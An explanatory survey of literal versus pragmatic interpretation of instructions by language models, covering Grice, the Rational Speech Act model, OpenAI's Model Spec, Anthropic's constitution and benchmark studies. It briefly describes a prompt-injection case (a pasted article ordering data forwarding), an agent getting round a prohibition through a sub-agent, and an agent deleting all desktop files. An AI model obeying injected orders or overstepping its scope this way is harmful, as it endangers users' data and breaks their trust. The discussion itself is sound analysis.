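# Literal and pragmatic listening in language models, and whether prompts and tools can change it

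## What literal and pragmatic listening are

Pragmatics is the branch of linguistics that studies how people work out what a speaker meant from the words they used. It matters for language models, the programs behind assistants such as ChatGPT, because people now give them work in ordinary sentences, which leave things out. A *literal listener* uses only what the words of an instruction mean, while a *pragmatic listener* also considers why a cooperative speaker chose those words in that situation.

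In a game where one player builds with coloured blocks to another player's orders, the builder has just put up a red tower and is told to "stack two blocks to the left of it". A literal listener takes the order to specify only a number and a place, so two green blocks satisfy it as well as two red ones, and the listener picks a colour at random. A pragmatic listener reasons that a speaker who wanted a new colour would have mentioned it, and stacks two red blocks. In *When Contextual Inference Fails*, Bila, Naszádi and colleagues (2026) test language models with orders of this kind. They describe the default as matching a new structure to the last one in colour and size unless the speaker says otherwise, and people follow it without any training. They also cite a case where the default failed, in which a builder in a Minecraft building game had to add a block of unstated colour to a finished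 row and reused the latest colour, but the other player's next message showed that the guess was wrong.

### Grice's maxims and implicature

The standard account of why such guesses usually succeed comes from the philosopher Grice's *Logic and Conversation* (1975). People in a conversation normally share some purpose, and each expects the others' contributions to serve it at that stage of the conversation. Grice called this the Cooperative Principle and sorted the expectations under it into four groups, the maxims. He gave a parallel for each from people doing a job together, which makes the maxims easy to apply to instructions.

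| Maxim | What it asks of a speaker | Parallel from joint work |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity | Give as much information as the purpose needs, and no more | Someone who needs four screws expects four, and neither two nor six |
| Quality | Do not say what you believe false or lack evidence for | Someone who needs sugar for a cake does not expect salt |
| Relation | Be relevant | Someone mixing a cake does not expect a good book, or the oven cloth yet |
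| Manner | Be clear, brief and orderly, and avoid ambiguity | A helper makes plain what they are doing and gets on with it |

What a speaker means can then differ from what the speaker says. A driver beside a stopped car says he is out of petrol, and a passer-by answers that there is a garage round the corner. The answer does not mention opening hours, but it would be irrelevant if the passer-by thought the garage was shut, so the driver infers that the garage is open, or may be, and has petrol to sell. Grice called such an unspoken message an *implicature*, and held that a listener must be able to work it out by argument. The listener reasons that the speaker said *p* and that nothing suggests the speaker has stopped cooperating. Saying *p* would be uncooperative unless the speaker thought *q*, the speaker knows that the listener can see this, and the speaker has done nothing to stop the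 listener from thinking *q*. So the speaker means *q*. In the block game, *p* is an order without a colour and *q* is "red, like the last one".

A speaker may also break a maxim openly. In Grice's example, a teacher writing to support a pupil's application for a philosophy job praises the pupil's English and attendance and stops there. The teacher knows the pupil and knows that the reader wants more, so the reader concludes that the pupil is no good at philosophy. Grice called this open breach *flouting*. *Flout at Your Own Risk* (VanderHoeven, Nath and Krishnaswamy, 2026), which studies language models in a block-building game, uses the word more broadly for any breach of a maxim, intended or not.

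The difference matters to anyone who follows instructions, because most bad instructions are bad by accident, and Grice's theory is little help with accidents. He explicitly limited his discussion of ambiguity to cases where the speaker intends the hearer to notice it. An accidental gap is closer to what he called a quiet violation, which is liable to mislead.

Even a deliberate omission can have several explanations. Someone who asks where a friend lives and hears "Somewhere in the South of France" will conclude that the speaker does not know the town. A builder could treat a missing colour in the same way, as a sign that the speaker does not know the colour, or does not care about it. Where several explanations would all preserve cooperation, Grice accepted that the implicature is just the open-ended "or" of them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Implicature* counts this lack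 of determinacy among the theory's problems, together with the fact that speakers often have goals besides informing. Conversation can tolerate some vagueness of this sort, but a builder has to put down blocks of some particular colour. (The entry also notes that Grice defined implicature for statements only, though people convey unspoken things through imperatives in much the same way.)

A speaker can cancel an implicature, but not literal content, without self-contradiction. Goodman and Frank, in *Pragmatic Language Interpretation as Probabilistic Inference*, give the example "Some of the students passed the exam; indeed, all of them did". The first half suggests that not all passed, and the second half withdraws the suggestion. A textbook chapter, *Conversational implicatures*, contrasts this with content that can't be cancelled. Someone who mentions "a book about the history of China"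 may lead the hearer to expect a long book, and can add that it is short, but can't add that it is not a book without contradiction. Likewise, "stack two blocks, green ones this time" is an acceptable order, but "stack two blocks, but only one" is contradictory. The number is part of the conventional meaning of the words, whereas the inference that the blocks should be red depends on an assumption about the speaker. Anything that undermines the assumption also removes the inference, including experience with a speaker whose words are reliable only at face value.

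### Ambiguous and underspecified instructions

"Stack two blocks" is *underspecified*, meaning that it leaves out something the builder needs. An *ambiguous* instruction has two or more readings that would lead to different actions. If the players face each other across the board, "put a red block to the left of the tower" is ambiguous even though it omits nothing, because "left" could mean the speaker's left or the builder's.

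Researchers distinguish ambiguity from underspecification in different ways. In *LHAW* (2026), a method for making long tasks underspecified in a controlled way, an ambiguous request allows several different answers, each potentially complete, while an underspecified one can't be solved until the agent obtains the missing information. *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (2026) treats ambiguity as a property of the wording and underspecification as a property of the wording together with its context, so the same request can be underspecified in one setting and complete in another. By that definition, the order in the block game is no longer underspecified once the red tower settles the colour. Bila and colleagues still call it underspecified because the words omit the colour. Their usage is more convenient for testing listeners, because literal and pragmatic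 listeners differ in whether they let the context settle what the words leave out.

When an instruction is ambiguous, the listener has a short list of candidate meanings to choose from, but when information is missing, the listener must first notice the gap and then think of candidates to fill it. *AM-Bench* (2026) tests AI agents on incomplete tasks, with ambiguous and missing information as separate conditions.

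### The Rational Speech Act model

The Rational Speech Act (RSA) model, which Frank and Goodman introduced in 2012, expresses the core of Grice's account as probabilities. *A practical introduction to the Rational Speech Act modeling framework* (Scontras, Tessler and Franke, 2021) explains the model with three objects: a blue square, a blue circle and a green square. The speaker has one of them in mind and may say only one word: "blue", "green", "square" or "circle". The listener has to work out which object the speaker means.

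The bottom layer is the literal listener, L0:

L0(s | u) ∝ P(s) × ⟦u⟧(s)

Here *s* is the object the speaker has in mind, *u* is the word, and P(s) is the prior, or how likely the listener thought each object was before hearing anything. ⟦u⟧(s) is 1 if the word is true of the object and 0 if it is false. ∝ means "proportional to", so the values on the right-hand side must be scaled to add up to 1 across all the objects. With equal priors, "blue" rules out the green square and leaves each of the two blue objects with probability 1/2.

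Next comes a speaker, S1, who chooses words by their effect on L0:

S1(u | s) ∝ exp(α × (ln L0(s | u) − C(u)))

C(u) is the penalty for saying the word, and α measures how reliably the speaker picks the best word. If all words have the same penalty and α is 1, S1 uses each word in proportion to the chance that L0 will pick the right object after hearing it. For the blue square, "blue" and "square" each give L0 a chance of 1/2, so S1 says each of them half the time. For the blue circle, "blue" gives a chance of 1/2 and "circle" gives a chance of 1, so S1 says "circle" with probability 2/3 and "blue" with probability 1/3.

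The pragmatic listener, L1, works backwards from that speaker:

L1(s | u) ∝ P(s) × S1(u | s)

When L1 hears "blue", it compares 1/2 for the square with 1/3 for the circle. Scaled to add up to 1, these become 0.6 and 0.4.

| Object | L0 after "blue" | Chance that S1 says "blue" for it | L1 after "blue" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue square | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0.6 |
| Blue circle | 1/2 | 1/3 | 0.4 |
| Green square | 0 | 0 | 0 |

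If the speaker had wanted the circle, "circle" would have been the better choice, so "blue" probably means the square. The builder reasons about red blocks in the same way.

Most of the maxims are inside the speaker formula. Write n(u) for the number of objects of which a word is true. With equal priors the formula becomes

S1(u | s) ∝ ⟦u⟧(s) × (1/n(u))^α × exp(−α × C(u))

and Scontras and colleagues match the three factors, truth, informativeness and economy, to Quality, Quantity and Manner. Relation has no factor of its own. Goodman and Frank bring it in by rewarding the speaker only for information about the topic of the conversation.

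L1's preference of 0.6 for the square is weak because a speaker with α at 1 still says "blue" a third of the time when it means the circle. With α at 2, L1 gives the square 0.71, and with α at 4 it gives 0.89. *Exploring the Rational Speech Act framework*, a tutorial that simulates the same game, uses a speaker who always picks the best word. That speaker never says "blue" for the circle, so a listener who knows this can be certain that "blue" means the square.

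People's judgments follow the model fairly closely in games this small. Goodman and Frank review experiments in which participants divided $100 among the objects to bet on which one the speaker meant. The average bets correlated strongly with the model's predictions once those predictions took into account the experimenters' measurements of which objects people already expected to hear about.

These definitions need adjusting for instructions, which are neither true nor false. In *How to talk so AI will learn* (Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues, 2022), a literal listener takes the action the instruction names, or acts at random if that action is unavailable. The speaker chooses words based on the results of the listener's actions, whereas S1 chooses them only for their effect on the listener's beliefs. The pragmatic listener again works backwards, this time to infer what the speaker values.

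### What the pragmatic listener needs

L1's accuracy depends on how well it models the speaker, starting with what else the speaker could have said. If "circle" is removed from the list of permitted words, the inference reverses. "Blue" is then the only true word for the circle and one of two for the square, so L1 gives the circle a probability of 2/3. Experimenters can fix such a list in advance, but an instruction in ordinary English has unlimited alternatives. Scontras and colleagues describe the choice of alternatives as an open issue with no settled practice.

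L1 also needs a prior over what the speaker might want. In the three-object game, the listener chooses the circle if its prior probability is more than 1.5 times the square's, even though the word favours the square. Expectations about the speaker's purpose also matter. *Nonliteral understanding of number words* (Kao, Wu and colleagues, 2014) modelled how people interpret remarks such as "The electric kettle cost 1,000 dollars". When the model allowed only for speakers who wanted to report the price, it interpreted the figure literally. The full model also allowed for speakers who wanted to convey that the kettle was too expensive, and it used people's estimates of what such things cost. Its interpretations of the price correlated with human ones at 0.968.

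L1 also assumes that the speaker is cooperative. A careless speaker who picks any true word at random says "blue" half the time, whether they mean the blue square or the blue circle. The word then gives no evidence about which of the two they mean, and L0's even split is the correct belief. An L1 that assumes an α of 4 is 89% sure of the square but right only half the time. If both blue objects are equally common, L0 is also right half the time, so the only harm is L1's false confidence. With other priors, L1 can also score worse. For example, if the speaker wants the blue circle 40% of the time and each square 30%, L1 still favours the blue square by 0.53 to 0.47, even with α back at 1, and is right in 43% of cases. A listener who ignored the choice of word and went by the frequencies would pick the circle and be right in 57%.

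Real speakers fall somewhere between the two. Goodman and Frank acknowledge much evidence that people are egocentric and make mistakes when they talk, and they treat RSA as a theory of what listeners assume, perhaps optimistically, about speakers. Listeners seem able to revise that assumption. In *Listeners Adapt to Speakers’ Pragmatic Competence*, Naszádi, Mayn and colleagues had 96 people play a similar game with a cooperative partner and with one who picked true words at random. With the random partner, the pragmatic choice was wrong in about a third of the unclear rounds. Participants still mostly made that choice, but their confidence fell over the rounds, whereas it rose with the cooperative partner.

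A listener may benefit more from a clearer speaker than from pragmatic reasoning. *Communicating with Speakers and Listeners of Different Pragmatic Levels* (Naszádi, Oliehoek and Monz, 2024) reports simulations in which a literal listener identified the right picture 80.5% of the time with a terse speaker, and adding pragmatic reasoning raised that to 81.2%. With a speaker who spelled out more, the figures were 85.5% and 85.6%. The simulated listeners had learned their words imperfectly, and the researchers chose the settings that made the difference between speakers largest, so the relative size of these gains is not a reliable guide to other cases. The results do suggest that reasoning about the speaker can add little when the listener is unsure what the words mean.

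### Infer, look or ask

A listener with an unclear instruction can infer what the speaker meant, look for evidence, ask, or decline to act. In some conditions, VanderHoeven and colleagues give their Builder, the model that carries out instructions, the first three options. It can make a move, call a tool that estimates how far a candidate move would advance the structure, or request clarification.

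Inference takes the least effort at the time, but its errors come without warning. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) gives coding agents underspecified jobs on computer infrastructure and scores two kinds of damage separately: acting on the wrong target, and doing more than the job called for. An agent's answers may also be consistent even when it guesses wrong. *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* (2026) drew ten programs from a model for each of a set of short programming tasks with underspecified descriptions. All ten programs behaved indistinguishably for 50.3% to 73.0% of the tasks, depending on the model and the benchmark. For those tasks, comparing the model's repeated answers would not have revealed that the description was incomplete.

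Looking takes time and computation, and it works only if the answer is somewhere the listener can look. The listener can glance into the box to see whether two red blocks are left, but can't find out which colour the speaker has in mind by looking unless the speaker has left a plan on the table.

Asking a question gets information directly from the person who has it, provided that person is present and willing to answer. VanderHoeven and colleagues reprint a dialogue from a human version of their game in which one player says only "The long." The builder picks out the yellow piece, asks whether the one that goes with it is green, and acts after hearing that it is. *AM-Bench* counts only explicit requests of this kind to the user or controller as clarification. It excludes an agent's checks on its own work, so the results don't mix asking with checking.

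In Bila and colleagues' game, a builder gains 10 points for a correct structure, loses 10 for a wrong one, and loses 5 for asking a question. A builder who asks and then builds correctly scores 5. One who guesses, with probability *p* of being right, scores 10*p* − 10(1 − *p*), or 20*p* − 10, on average, so guessing is better than asking only when *p* is above 0.75. Under the same scoring, an L1 that gives the square a probability of 0.6 among the three objects should ask, because a guess would score only 2 on average. An L1 that gives it 0.89 should guess, which would score about 8 on average. If the speaker was in fact careless, that guess scores 0 on average, so misplaced trust in the speaker leaves the L1 5 points worse off than if it had asked.

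The threshold depends on the points at stake. In a pilot of the same game where asking carried no penalty, models asked a question on nearly every underspecified trial. With a gain of *G* points for success, a loss of *L* for failure and a deduction of *c* for asking, acting without asking has the higher expected score when *p* exceeds 1 − *c*/(*G* + *L*). If a wrong move loses 1,000 points instead of 10, as it might when the order is to delete a database, the listener needs to be more than 99.5% sure to act without asking.

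## How literally developers want their models to read instructions

Companies that train language models choose how literally the models should take their users, and two of these companies have published documents that bear on that choice. OpenAI has the Model Spec, which describes how its GPT models should behave, and Anthropic has a constitution for its model Claude. Both companies ask for more than literal obedience, but OpenAI also limits what its models may infer, and in some matters it accepts only explicit words.

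### Wording and intention

OpenAI reorganised the Spec around five values on 29 October 2026, and it calls faithfulness to human intent the foundation. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* argues that models whose actions have larger consequences must "go beyond just interpreting the specific instructions they receive", because instructions don't cover every situation. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定* (2026) compares the August and October texts and reports that following an instruction now requires the model to understand who is trying to achieve what, as well as read the words literally.

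In a passage quoted in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026), OpenAI warns against reading instructions either too literally or too freely. A model that follows instructions only literally is least useful when its users failed to foresee something, but one that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" substitutes its own judgment for theirs. In OpenAI's example, a user wants to send an angry email. The model can point out that the user may regret sending it, but it must not treat its prediction of regret as a decision the user has already made.

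The previous year's text, OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), set a similar limit. The model was to consider the intention and context behind an instruction but never pursue goals that the instruction neither stated nor logically required. If a user described trouble with a colleague, for example, the model could suggest ways to approach the colleague but could not send a message on its own initiative. Mowshowitz found the old and new texts similar in philosophy and practice, so the 2025 examples are still a fair guide to what OpenAI wants.

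Under one 2026 addition, GPT should not get around a prohibition by delegating the forbidden act or doing it indirectly. Suppose a user tells a coding agent not to touch the database. Read literally, the instruction doesn't apply to a second agent that the first one starts, but the user obviously wants the database left alone, so the pragmatic reading is stricter here.

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes the values and behaviour that Anthropic intends for Claude, and the company also uses the text in training. Anthropic wants Claude to apply broad principles in new situations instead of following specific rules mechanically. It acknowledges that rules make a model more predictable and easier to test, and it keeps a few "hard constraints" for high-stakes behaviour. But it argues that rules can work badly in situations nobody anticipated, or "when followed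 too rigidly". The argument is about Anthropic's own rules for Claude, but a user's instruction has the same weakness, because the user also writes it before knowing everything the model will encounter.

### What a model may infer and what needs explicit words

OpenAI gives every instruction in the Spec a level of authority. Users can't override instructions at the top levels. The two lowest levels differ in whether a hint is enough to override them. Context can override a *guideline*, so a user who asks for a realistic pirate has implicitly lifted the guideline against swearing. The model must keep to a *user-level* default unless it is explicitly told otherwise.

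Objectivity is a user-level default, so users can ask the model to argue for one side. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that the model should not infer that wish just from what it thinks they want to hear. An hour of complaints about a politician is plenty of evidence of which answer would please the user, but the model is supposed to disregard it. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that an explicit request keeps such a shift visible. Users might not notice a shift based on hints alone.

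OpenAI's October 2026 text requires the model to have explicit and specific permission for side effects that would burden the user well beyond what the request naturally implies, or that would harm other people beyond what social norms allow. A plausible guess that the user wouldn't mind is not enough. Mowshowitz regrets that OpenAI also lowered the principle on side effects from the highest level to the user level, which makes it a default that users can explicitly override.

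Past conversations raise the question of how long an instruction lasts. The model should carry over preferences and corrections so that users needn't repeat them, while distinguishing what a user said from what it inferred. 日本時事新聞 describes a case from the new Spec in which a user who once asked the model not to let them order sweets on impulse now asks it to order a lava cake. OpenAI considers it a violation to simply place the order, which ignores the earlier request, or to flatly refuse, which gives that request too much weight. The model should ask whether this is a deliberate exception or whether the user would like to wait a little before deciding.

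### Filling gaps and asking

In 2025, OpenAI told its models that when a user's intention is unclear, they should give an answer that holds up under several readings, or make a safe guess, and should state their assumptions and ask questions where appropriate. They should assume that users want roughly what an average, reasonable person would want, and so avoid trivial questions. OpenAI told agents, which act as well as answer, to minimize the expected irreversible harm from a misunderstanding.

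| What the user sends | What is unclear | What OpenAI wants the model to do |
|---|---|---|
| An error message and nothing else | What the task is | Assume that the user wants an explanation |
| An order to plan and book a business trip to London | Budget, type of flight, deadline for booking | Propose non-stop flights, a $4,000 limit and a 24-hour deadline, then ask before booking |
| An order to unsubscribe from unread newsletters and delete six months of old promotional emails | Which newsletters count as unread, and whether the user might want anything back | Show the list first and offer to archive the emails instead of deleting them |
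| A request to summarise a pasted article, which ends with an order to forward private data | Whether the user wrote the order or even saw it | Draft the summary, ask about the order and forward nothing |

In the email case, the user explicitly said "deleting", so a literal listener would delete. OpenAI wants the model to hesitate because a mistake would be hard to undo, and offering to archive instead would make a mistake less harmful. Under the block game's scoring, cutting the possible loss from 1,000 points to 10 lowers the certainty needed to act without asking from 99.5% to 75%. A reversible action can therefore make a question unnecessary, although in this case OpenAI has the model ask anyway.

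OpenAI also says the model should lean towards asking before it does anything with serious consequences when an instruction seems to conflict with what the user otherwise wants, when the user may have made a slip such as leaving out a "not", or when it is unclear who wrote the instruction. Grice's listener would go wrong in all these cases, because the user may not have chosen the words on purpose.

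Asking questions can do harm beyond interrupting the user. In the 2025 text, OpenAI warns that an agent that asks for approval of every trivial step may train its user to approve everything automatically. Asking before a deletion then no longer protects the user. OpenAI suggests agreeing at the start on which sub-goals the agent may pursue, what it may spend or alter, and when it must stop and ask.

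### What OpenAI says about its released models

All this describes a target, and OpenAI admits that its production models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*). In March 2026 OpenAI said that it usually writes the Spec zero to three months ahead of its models' current behaviour. It explained that training may lag behind a revision, may accidentally teach something contrary to the Spec, and cannot cover every situation. A model can also give the right outputs in training for unintended reasons, then behave differently in a new situation. That last possibility matters for anyone who relies on a model to grasp their intention, because OpenAI most wants good judgment in unfamiliar situations.

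OpenAI released a set of test scenarios with the March post and reports that its newer models comply with the Spec better than its older ones. It attributes a small part of the improvement to judging old models by recent policies. The scenarios cover the whole Spec, from honesty to safety limits, so a higher overall score doesn't establish that a model has become less literal. It can also be hard to judge this from release notes. In February 2026, OpenAI promised that an update to GPT-5.2 Instant, one of the models behind ChatGPT, would bring a more measured tone that suited the context better. A user can't tell from that whether the model will reuse the last colour when an order leaves the colour out. The user would have to test that particular model, since families of models may differ.

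### When a literal reading serves the user better

Many instructions to a model come from software. A company might have a program that sends each customer's email to the model with the same instruction, "Return the order number", and passes the reply straight to a database. The database needs only the number, so if the model adds an apology because the customer sounds upset, the program can't use the reply. OpenAI notes that output used by an application typically has to follow a precise format.

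The fixed sentence also gives a pragmatic listener very little to work with. The program sends the same words *u* whatever the situation *s*, so in the RSA model the chance of hearing them is the same for every *s*, and

L1(s | u) ∝ P(s) × constant ∝ P(s)

The listener's beliefs don't change. The writer's reasons for the sentence can still help the listener understand its general purpose, but the fact that it doesn't mention this particular email has no meaning.

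Configuration changes are a good argument for literal reading, even when a person writes the instruction. Suppose a file makes a program wait 10 seconds for a reply and try five times before it gives up, and an engineer writes, "Change the timeout to 30 seconds." A literal listener changes only that number. A model that considers the purpose may notice that the longest total wait has risen from 50 seconds to 150, conclude that nobody would want that, and cut the attempts to two. This is sensible but may be wrong, because the engineer might know that the server needs five attempts to start responding, even though the file doesn't record this. The engineer also expects only one line to change, and may not discover the second change until something fails.

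The better response is to change the timeout and mention the 150 seconds. This fits the 2025 Spec, which required the model to stay within the agreed scope even if going outside it seemed to be in the user's interest, and to seek approval if a wider scope would give a much better result. Reasoning about the purpose of the request is still useful, because without it the model wouldn't know to mention the 150 seconds.

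When an action is irreversible, it helps to treat the instruction as an upper limit on what the agent may do. An order to delete one folder does not permit deleting a second that looks equally useless. But the instruction is not always enough reason to act. As the example of the promotional emails shows, an agent that took "deleting" at face value could do lasting harm while following its instructions exactly.

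### When it fails, and the cost of reading too much

In the 2025 Spec's short example of a misunderstood task, a user says "clean up my desktop" and the model deletes all the files. This satisfies the words, since an empty desktop is clean. A pragmatic listener would consider what else the user could have said. Someone who wanted the files gone would probably have said "delete my desktop files", which is just as short, so "clean up" suggests sorting them into folders. The listener also knows that people generally keep files because they want them, and that sorting is easy to reverse. Because all of this favours sorting, the model hardly needs to ask first.

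Literal listening fails more completely when the message contains no instruction, as with the bare error message. It can also be dangerous when one message contains text written by several people. In the pasted article example, the user's message includes an order in plain English to forward private data, and only a listener who asks why this user would want that has a reason not to comply.

Reading too much into a request also causes problems, as another case in the 2025 Spec illustrates, perhaps unintentionally. A user asks whether the tooth fairy is real. OpenAI approves of a reply that some people believe in her and some don't, and marks a plain "no" as a violation, because a parent might be asking with a child listening. But the message contains no sign of a child, and an adult who wanted a straight answer gets an evasive one without learning why. People can reword a request that came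 out badly much more easily than they can correct an assumption the model never mentioned.

OpenAI says it writes explicit defaults partly because a model rarely knows a user's full situation, intentions or plans for the result. Explicit defaults also make behaviour easier to predict. Mowshowitz complains that many of the examples added in October 2026 have several independent reasons that support the same answer, so they don't show a model or a reader what to do when the reasons conflict.

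## Testing a model by asking what an instruction means

The simplest way to test a model's listening is to describe a situation, quote what someone said, and ask what that person meant. *A fine-grained comparison of pragmatic language understanding in humans and language models* (Hu, Floyd and colleagues, 2022) used multiple-choice questions of this kind that other researchers had written for people. In one, Nate is just leaving the house when his wife points to a full rubbish bag and asks, "Are you going out?" The model has to choose what she might mean.

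| Answer option | What choosing it suggests |
|---|---|
| She wants Nate to take the rubbish out | Pragmatic reading, the correct answer |
| She wants to know Nate's plans | Literal reading |
| She wants Nate to bring his friends over | Distractor: a loose association with going out |
| She wants Nate to spend more time with the family | Distractor: overlap with the wording of the story |

The wrong options distinguish two kinds of failure. A model that chooses "plans" has understood the sentence but missed what it implies, while one that chooses the friends has probably relied on associations without understanding much. The literal option has to suit the material. In *Unveiling the Limits of Large Language Models in Inferring Pragmatic Meaning* (2026), where some people reply with a smile or silence, a literal option describes the behaviour, as in "B remained silent".

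A model can sometimes find the pragmatic reading without the story. When Hu and colleagues removed the stories and kept only the utterances, accuracy fell most on irony and much less on indirect requests. People use "I am getting cold" as a request so often that a listener hardly needs to know about the open window. A model can therefore pass some of these items by recognizing the phrase, without inferring why the speaker chose it. *DRInQ* (2026) controls for this by keeping the utterance fixed and varying the context.

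### Three measures

Accuracy is the share of items on which the model chooses the pragmatic reading. Blind guessing scores 25% with four options and 50% with two, so scores from different tests are not directly comparable.

The second measure is the share of errors that are literal. With one literal option and two distractors, random errors would be literal a third of the time. This share can mislead without the accuracy beside it, because

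literal answers as a share of all answers = (1 − accuracy) × literal share of errors

Cao, Korhonen and Liu (2026), in *PILAPS*, gave eight models and ten native speakers English sitcom dialogues in which a character flouts a maxim. The models took the literal reading in 31% of all answers and the people in 12.5%, mainly because the models were wrong more often (47% against 21%). The share of wrong answers that were literal was similar, at 65% for the models and 60% for the people.

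A third measure compares the model's answers with the whole spread of human answers, since people often disagree about what someone meant. Suppose half of a group puts a remark at 60 on a scale from 0 to 100 and half puts it at 80, while a model always answers 70. The averages match, but the *Wasserstein distance*, which is how far the answers would have to move on average to turn one distribution into the other, is 10.

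All three measures also depend on how the researcher gets an answer from the model. The researcher can read the probability the model assigns to each answer, or ask the model a question and use its reply. *Evaluating Pragmatic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) compares the two methods on the inference from "some" to "not all", because a model might look competent under only one.

### From 2022 to 2026

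Hu and colleagues tested models on seven phenomena: polite deceits, indirect requests, irony, flouted maxims, metaphor, jokes, and whether two sentences form a coherent story. The prompts were zero-shot, with almost the same instructions the human participants got and no worked examples. They took the option number with the highest probability as the model's answer. They presented each item with its options in five different orders so that a preference for "1" would not help.

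The smallest of the seven models did no better than chance. Accuracy jumped at about a billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up a model, and the two best models, Flan-T5 (XL) and OpenAI's text-davinci-002, scored close to people on some tasks. When these two models were wrong, they tended to choose the literal option over the distractors, as people did. The researchers concluded that the larger models probably understood the words and failed at a later step.

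The models did worst on jokes, irony and flouted maxims, where a speaker breaks an expectation. The good scores are also open to doubt, because shuffling the words of the stories left accuracy reasonable on most tasks other than metaphor. The models may have relied more on which words appeared than on what happened.

Cao and colleagues gave most of these items to newer models in 2026 and added harder ones from the sitcom *The Big Bang Theory*. The table shows the English results for five of their eight models. The last two columns average scores on the same three phenomena (humour, irony and flouted maxims), so the difference between them comes from the test material.

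| Model | Indirect requests, older items | Three hard phenomena, older items | Three hard phenomena, sitcom dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.5-Flash | 96.7% | 98.6% | 86.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 93.3% | 86.1% | 70.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 80.0% | 74.7% | 50.6% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 95.0% | 67.9% | 40.6% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 88.3% | 45.8% | 32.8% |
| Native speakers | – | – | 76.7% |

The best model answers nearly all the older items correctly, even though the researchers switched off or minimised the models' built-in reasoning. It may have memorised some of the answers, since the items have been online for years. Gemini-3.5-Flash also beat the native speakers on the sitcom dialogue. Those speakers were ten people from one university who were told to go with their first interpretation, so their score isn't an upper limit on human performance.

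The column on indirect requests is the most relevant to instructions, and its scores have little relation to those in the other columns. Llama-3.3-70B is among the best at requests but fails most of the sitcom items. A general score for "pragmatics" is therefore a poor guide to whether a model will recognize an indirect request. Language also matters. Llama-3.2-3B scores 88.3% on English requests but only 36.7% on the Chinese versions.

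The models' errors still tend to be literal, as Hu and colleagues found earlier. Across the eight models, more than 84% of the errors on indirect requests and irony in the older items were literal, in both languages. On the sitcom dialogue, literal readings made up a larger share of the models' errors than of the people's for every phenomenon. The difference was widest on Chinese irony, where 76% of the models' errors were literal, compared with 15% of the people's, although the people made only 20 errors there.

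### Guessing a number from a clue

Multiple-choice tests score each reading as right or wrong, but a listener can also be slightly off. *On the Same Wavelength?* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses the party game Wavelength to measure how far off a guess is. A speaker sees a number from 0 to 100 on a scale between two opposites, such as hot (0) and cold (100), and gives a clue of one or two words. The listener then guesses the number. For a target of 70 on that scale, one person gave the clue "early winter", and the average human guess was 76.3.

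The researchers chose 50 pairs of opposites and set two targets for each pair. People wrote several clues for each target, 15 other people guessed the target from each clue, and the researchers kept the clue that produced the closest guesses. They then collected more guesses for each selected clue, for a total of 40. That total includes the 15 guesses used to select the clue, which slightly overstates the human listeners' accuracy.

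The models tested were Llama 3, Gemma 3 and Qwen3 in three sizes each, from 3 billion to 70 billion parameters, as well as DeepSeek-V3, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1. With direct prompting the model answered at once, while with *chain-of-thought* prompting it first reasoned step by step in writing.

Within each family, larger models guessed better, and chain of thought generally helped. The largest models came close to people even with direct prompting, and the best model's guesses in each family typically correlated above 0.9 with the average human guesses. When two of the models later judged clues, Qwen3 32B missed the target by an average of 9.85 points with the human clues, Llama 3.3 70B by 8.54, and human judges by 8.98.

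However, the models' guesses varied much less than people's. This could matter for instructions, because a listener that is too sure of one reading will guess when it should ask. But the comparison is only suggestive, because forty people can disagree while each of them is certain, so the spread of their guesses doesn't show how unsure any one of them is.

#### Adding RSA to the models

Qiu and colleagues also added a Rational Speech Act layer on top of the language models. They treated a language model's ordinary guesses as the literal listener L0, and had the same model write one alternative clue for each possible number, in steps of five. They then used these to compute the pragmatic listener L1, which rates each number by how well it would explain the choice of this clue over the others.

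This did not significantly improve listening accuracy. It brought the spread of guesses closer to people's under direct prompting, but added nothing to chain of thought. The researchers suspect that L0 was already too sure of itself. With equal priors and α at 1, L1 compares two numbers *a* and *b* like this:

L1(a | u) / L1(b | u) = [L0(a | u) / L0(b | u)] × [D(b) / D(a)]

D(a) is the sum of L0(a | u′) over all the clues *u′* under consideration, so it is large when many clues point to *a*. Suppose L0 gives 75 a probability of 0.98 and 65 a probability of 0.01. L1 will give 65 a higher probability than 75 only if D(75) is more than 98 times D(65). That is very unlikely with about twenty clues, one of which the model wrote specifically for 65.

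Better alternative clues would not have helped much. Qwen3 32B with chain of thought and RSA missed by 10.05 points using its own alternatives and by 9.93 using those of the 4-billion-parameter version, which is a worse speaker. Another possible explanation is that the "literal listener" RSA starts from was already pragmatic, so RSA repeated work the model had done. In many of the written chains of thought, the models were already comparing the clue with others the speaker might have used.

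Speaking was different. Here the model proposed 32 clues, and RSA favoured those from which the model, acting as listener, would recover the target:

S1(u | s) ∝ S0(u | s) × L0(s | u)

S0 is the model's ordinary way of choosing clues. The table gives the average distance between guess and target for clues that Qwen3 32B chose, so lower is better.

| Source of the clues | Qwen3 32B guesses | People guess |
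|---|---|---|
| Direct prompting | 14.39 | 15.48 |
| Chain of thought | 12.25 | 14.23 |
| Direct prompting with RSA | 7.66 | 11.92 |
| Chain of thought with RSA | 6.79 | 11.61 |
| Human speakers | 9.85 | 8.98 |

RSA improved the clues whether Qwen3 32B or people interpreted them, but the model's clues were better than the human ones only when Qwen3 32B was the listener. RSA had chosen clues that suited how the model interprets them, and people interpret them a little differently. For a target of 60 on a scale from short to long, direct prompting produced "jeans", which people placed at 84.4. RSA replaced it with "novella", which they placed at 49.0. A human speaker's clue, "Hollywood movie", was placed at 59.

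RSA probably helped models more as speakers than as listeners because they had more room to improve as speakers, and because a speaker can test each candidate utterance on an imagined listener before choosing one. The strongest models had almost no room to improve as listeners on this measure.

### Picking out colours

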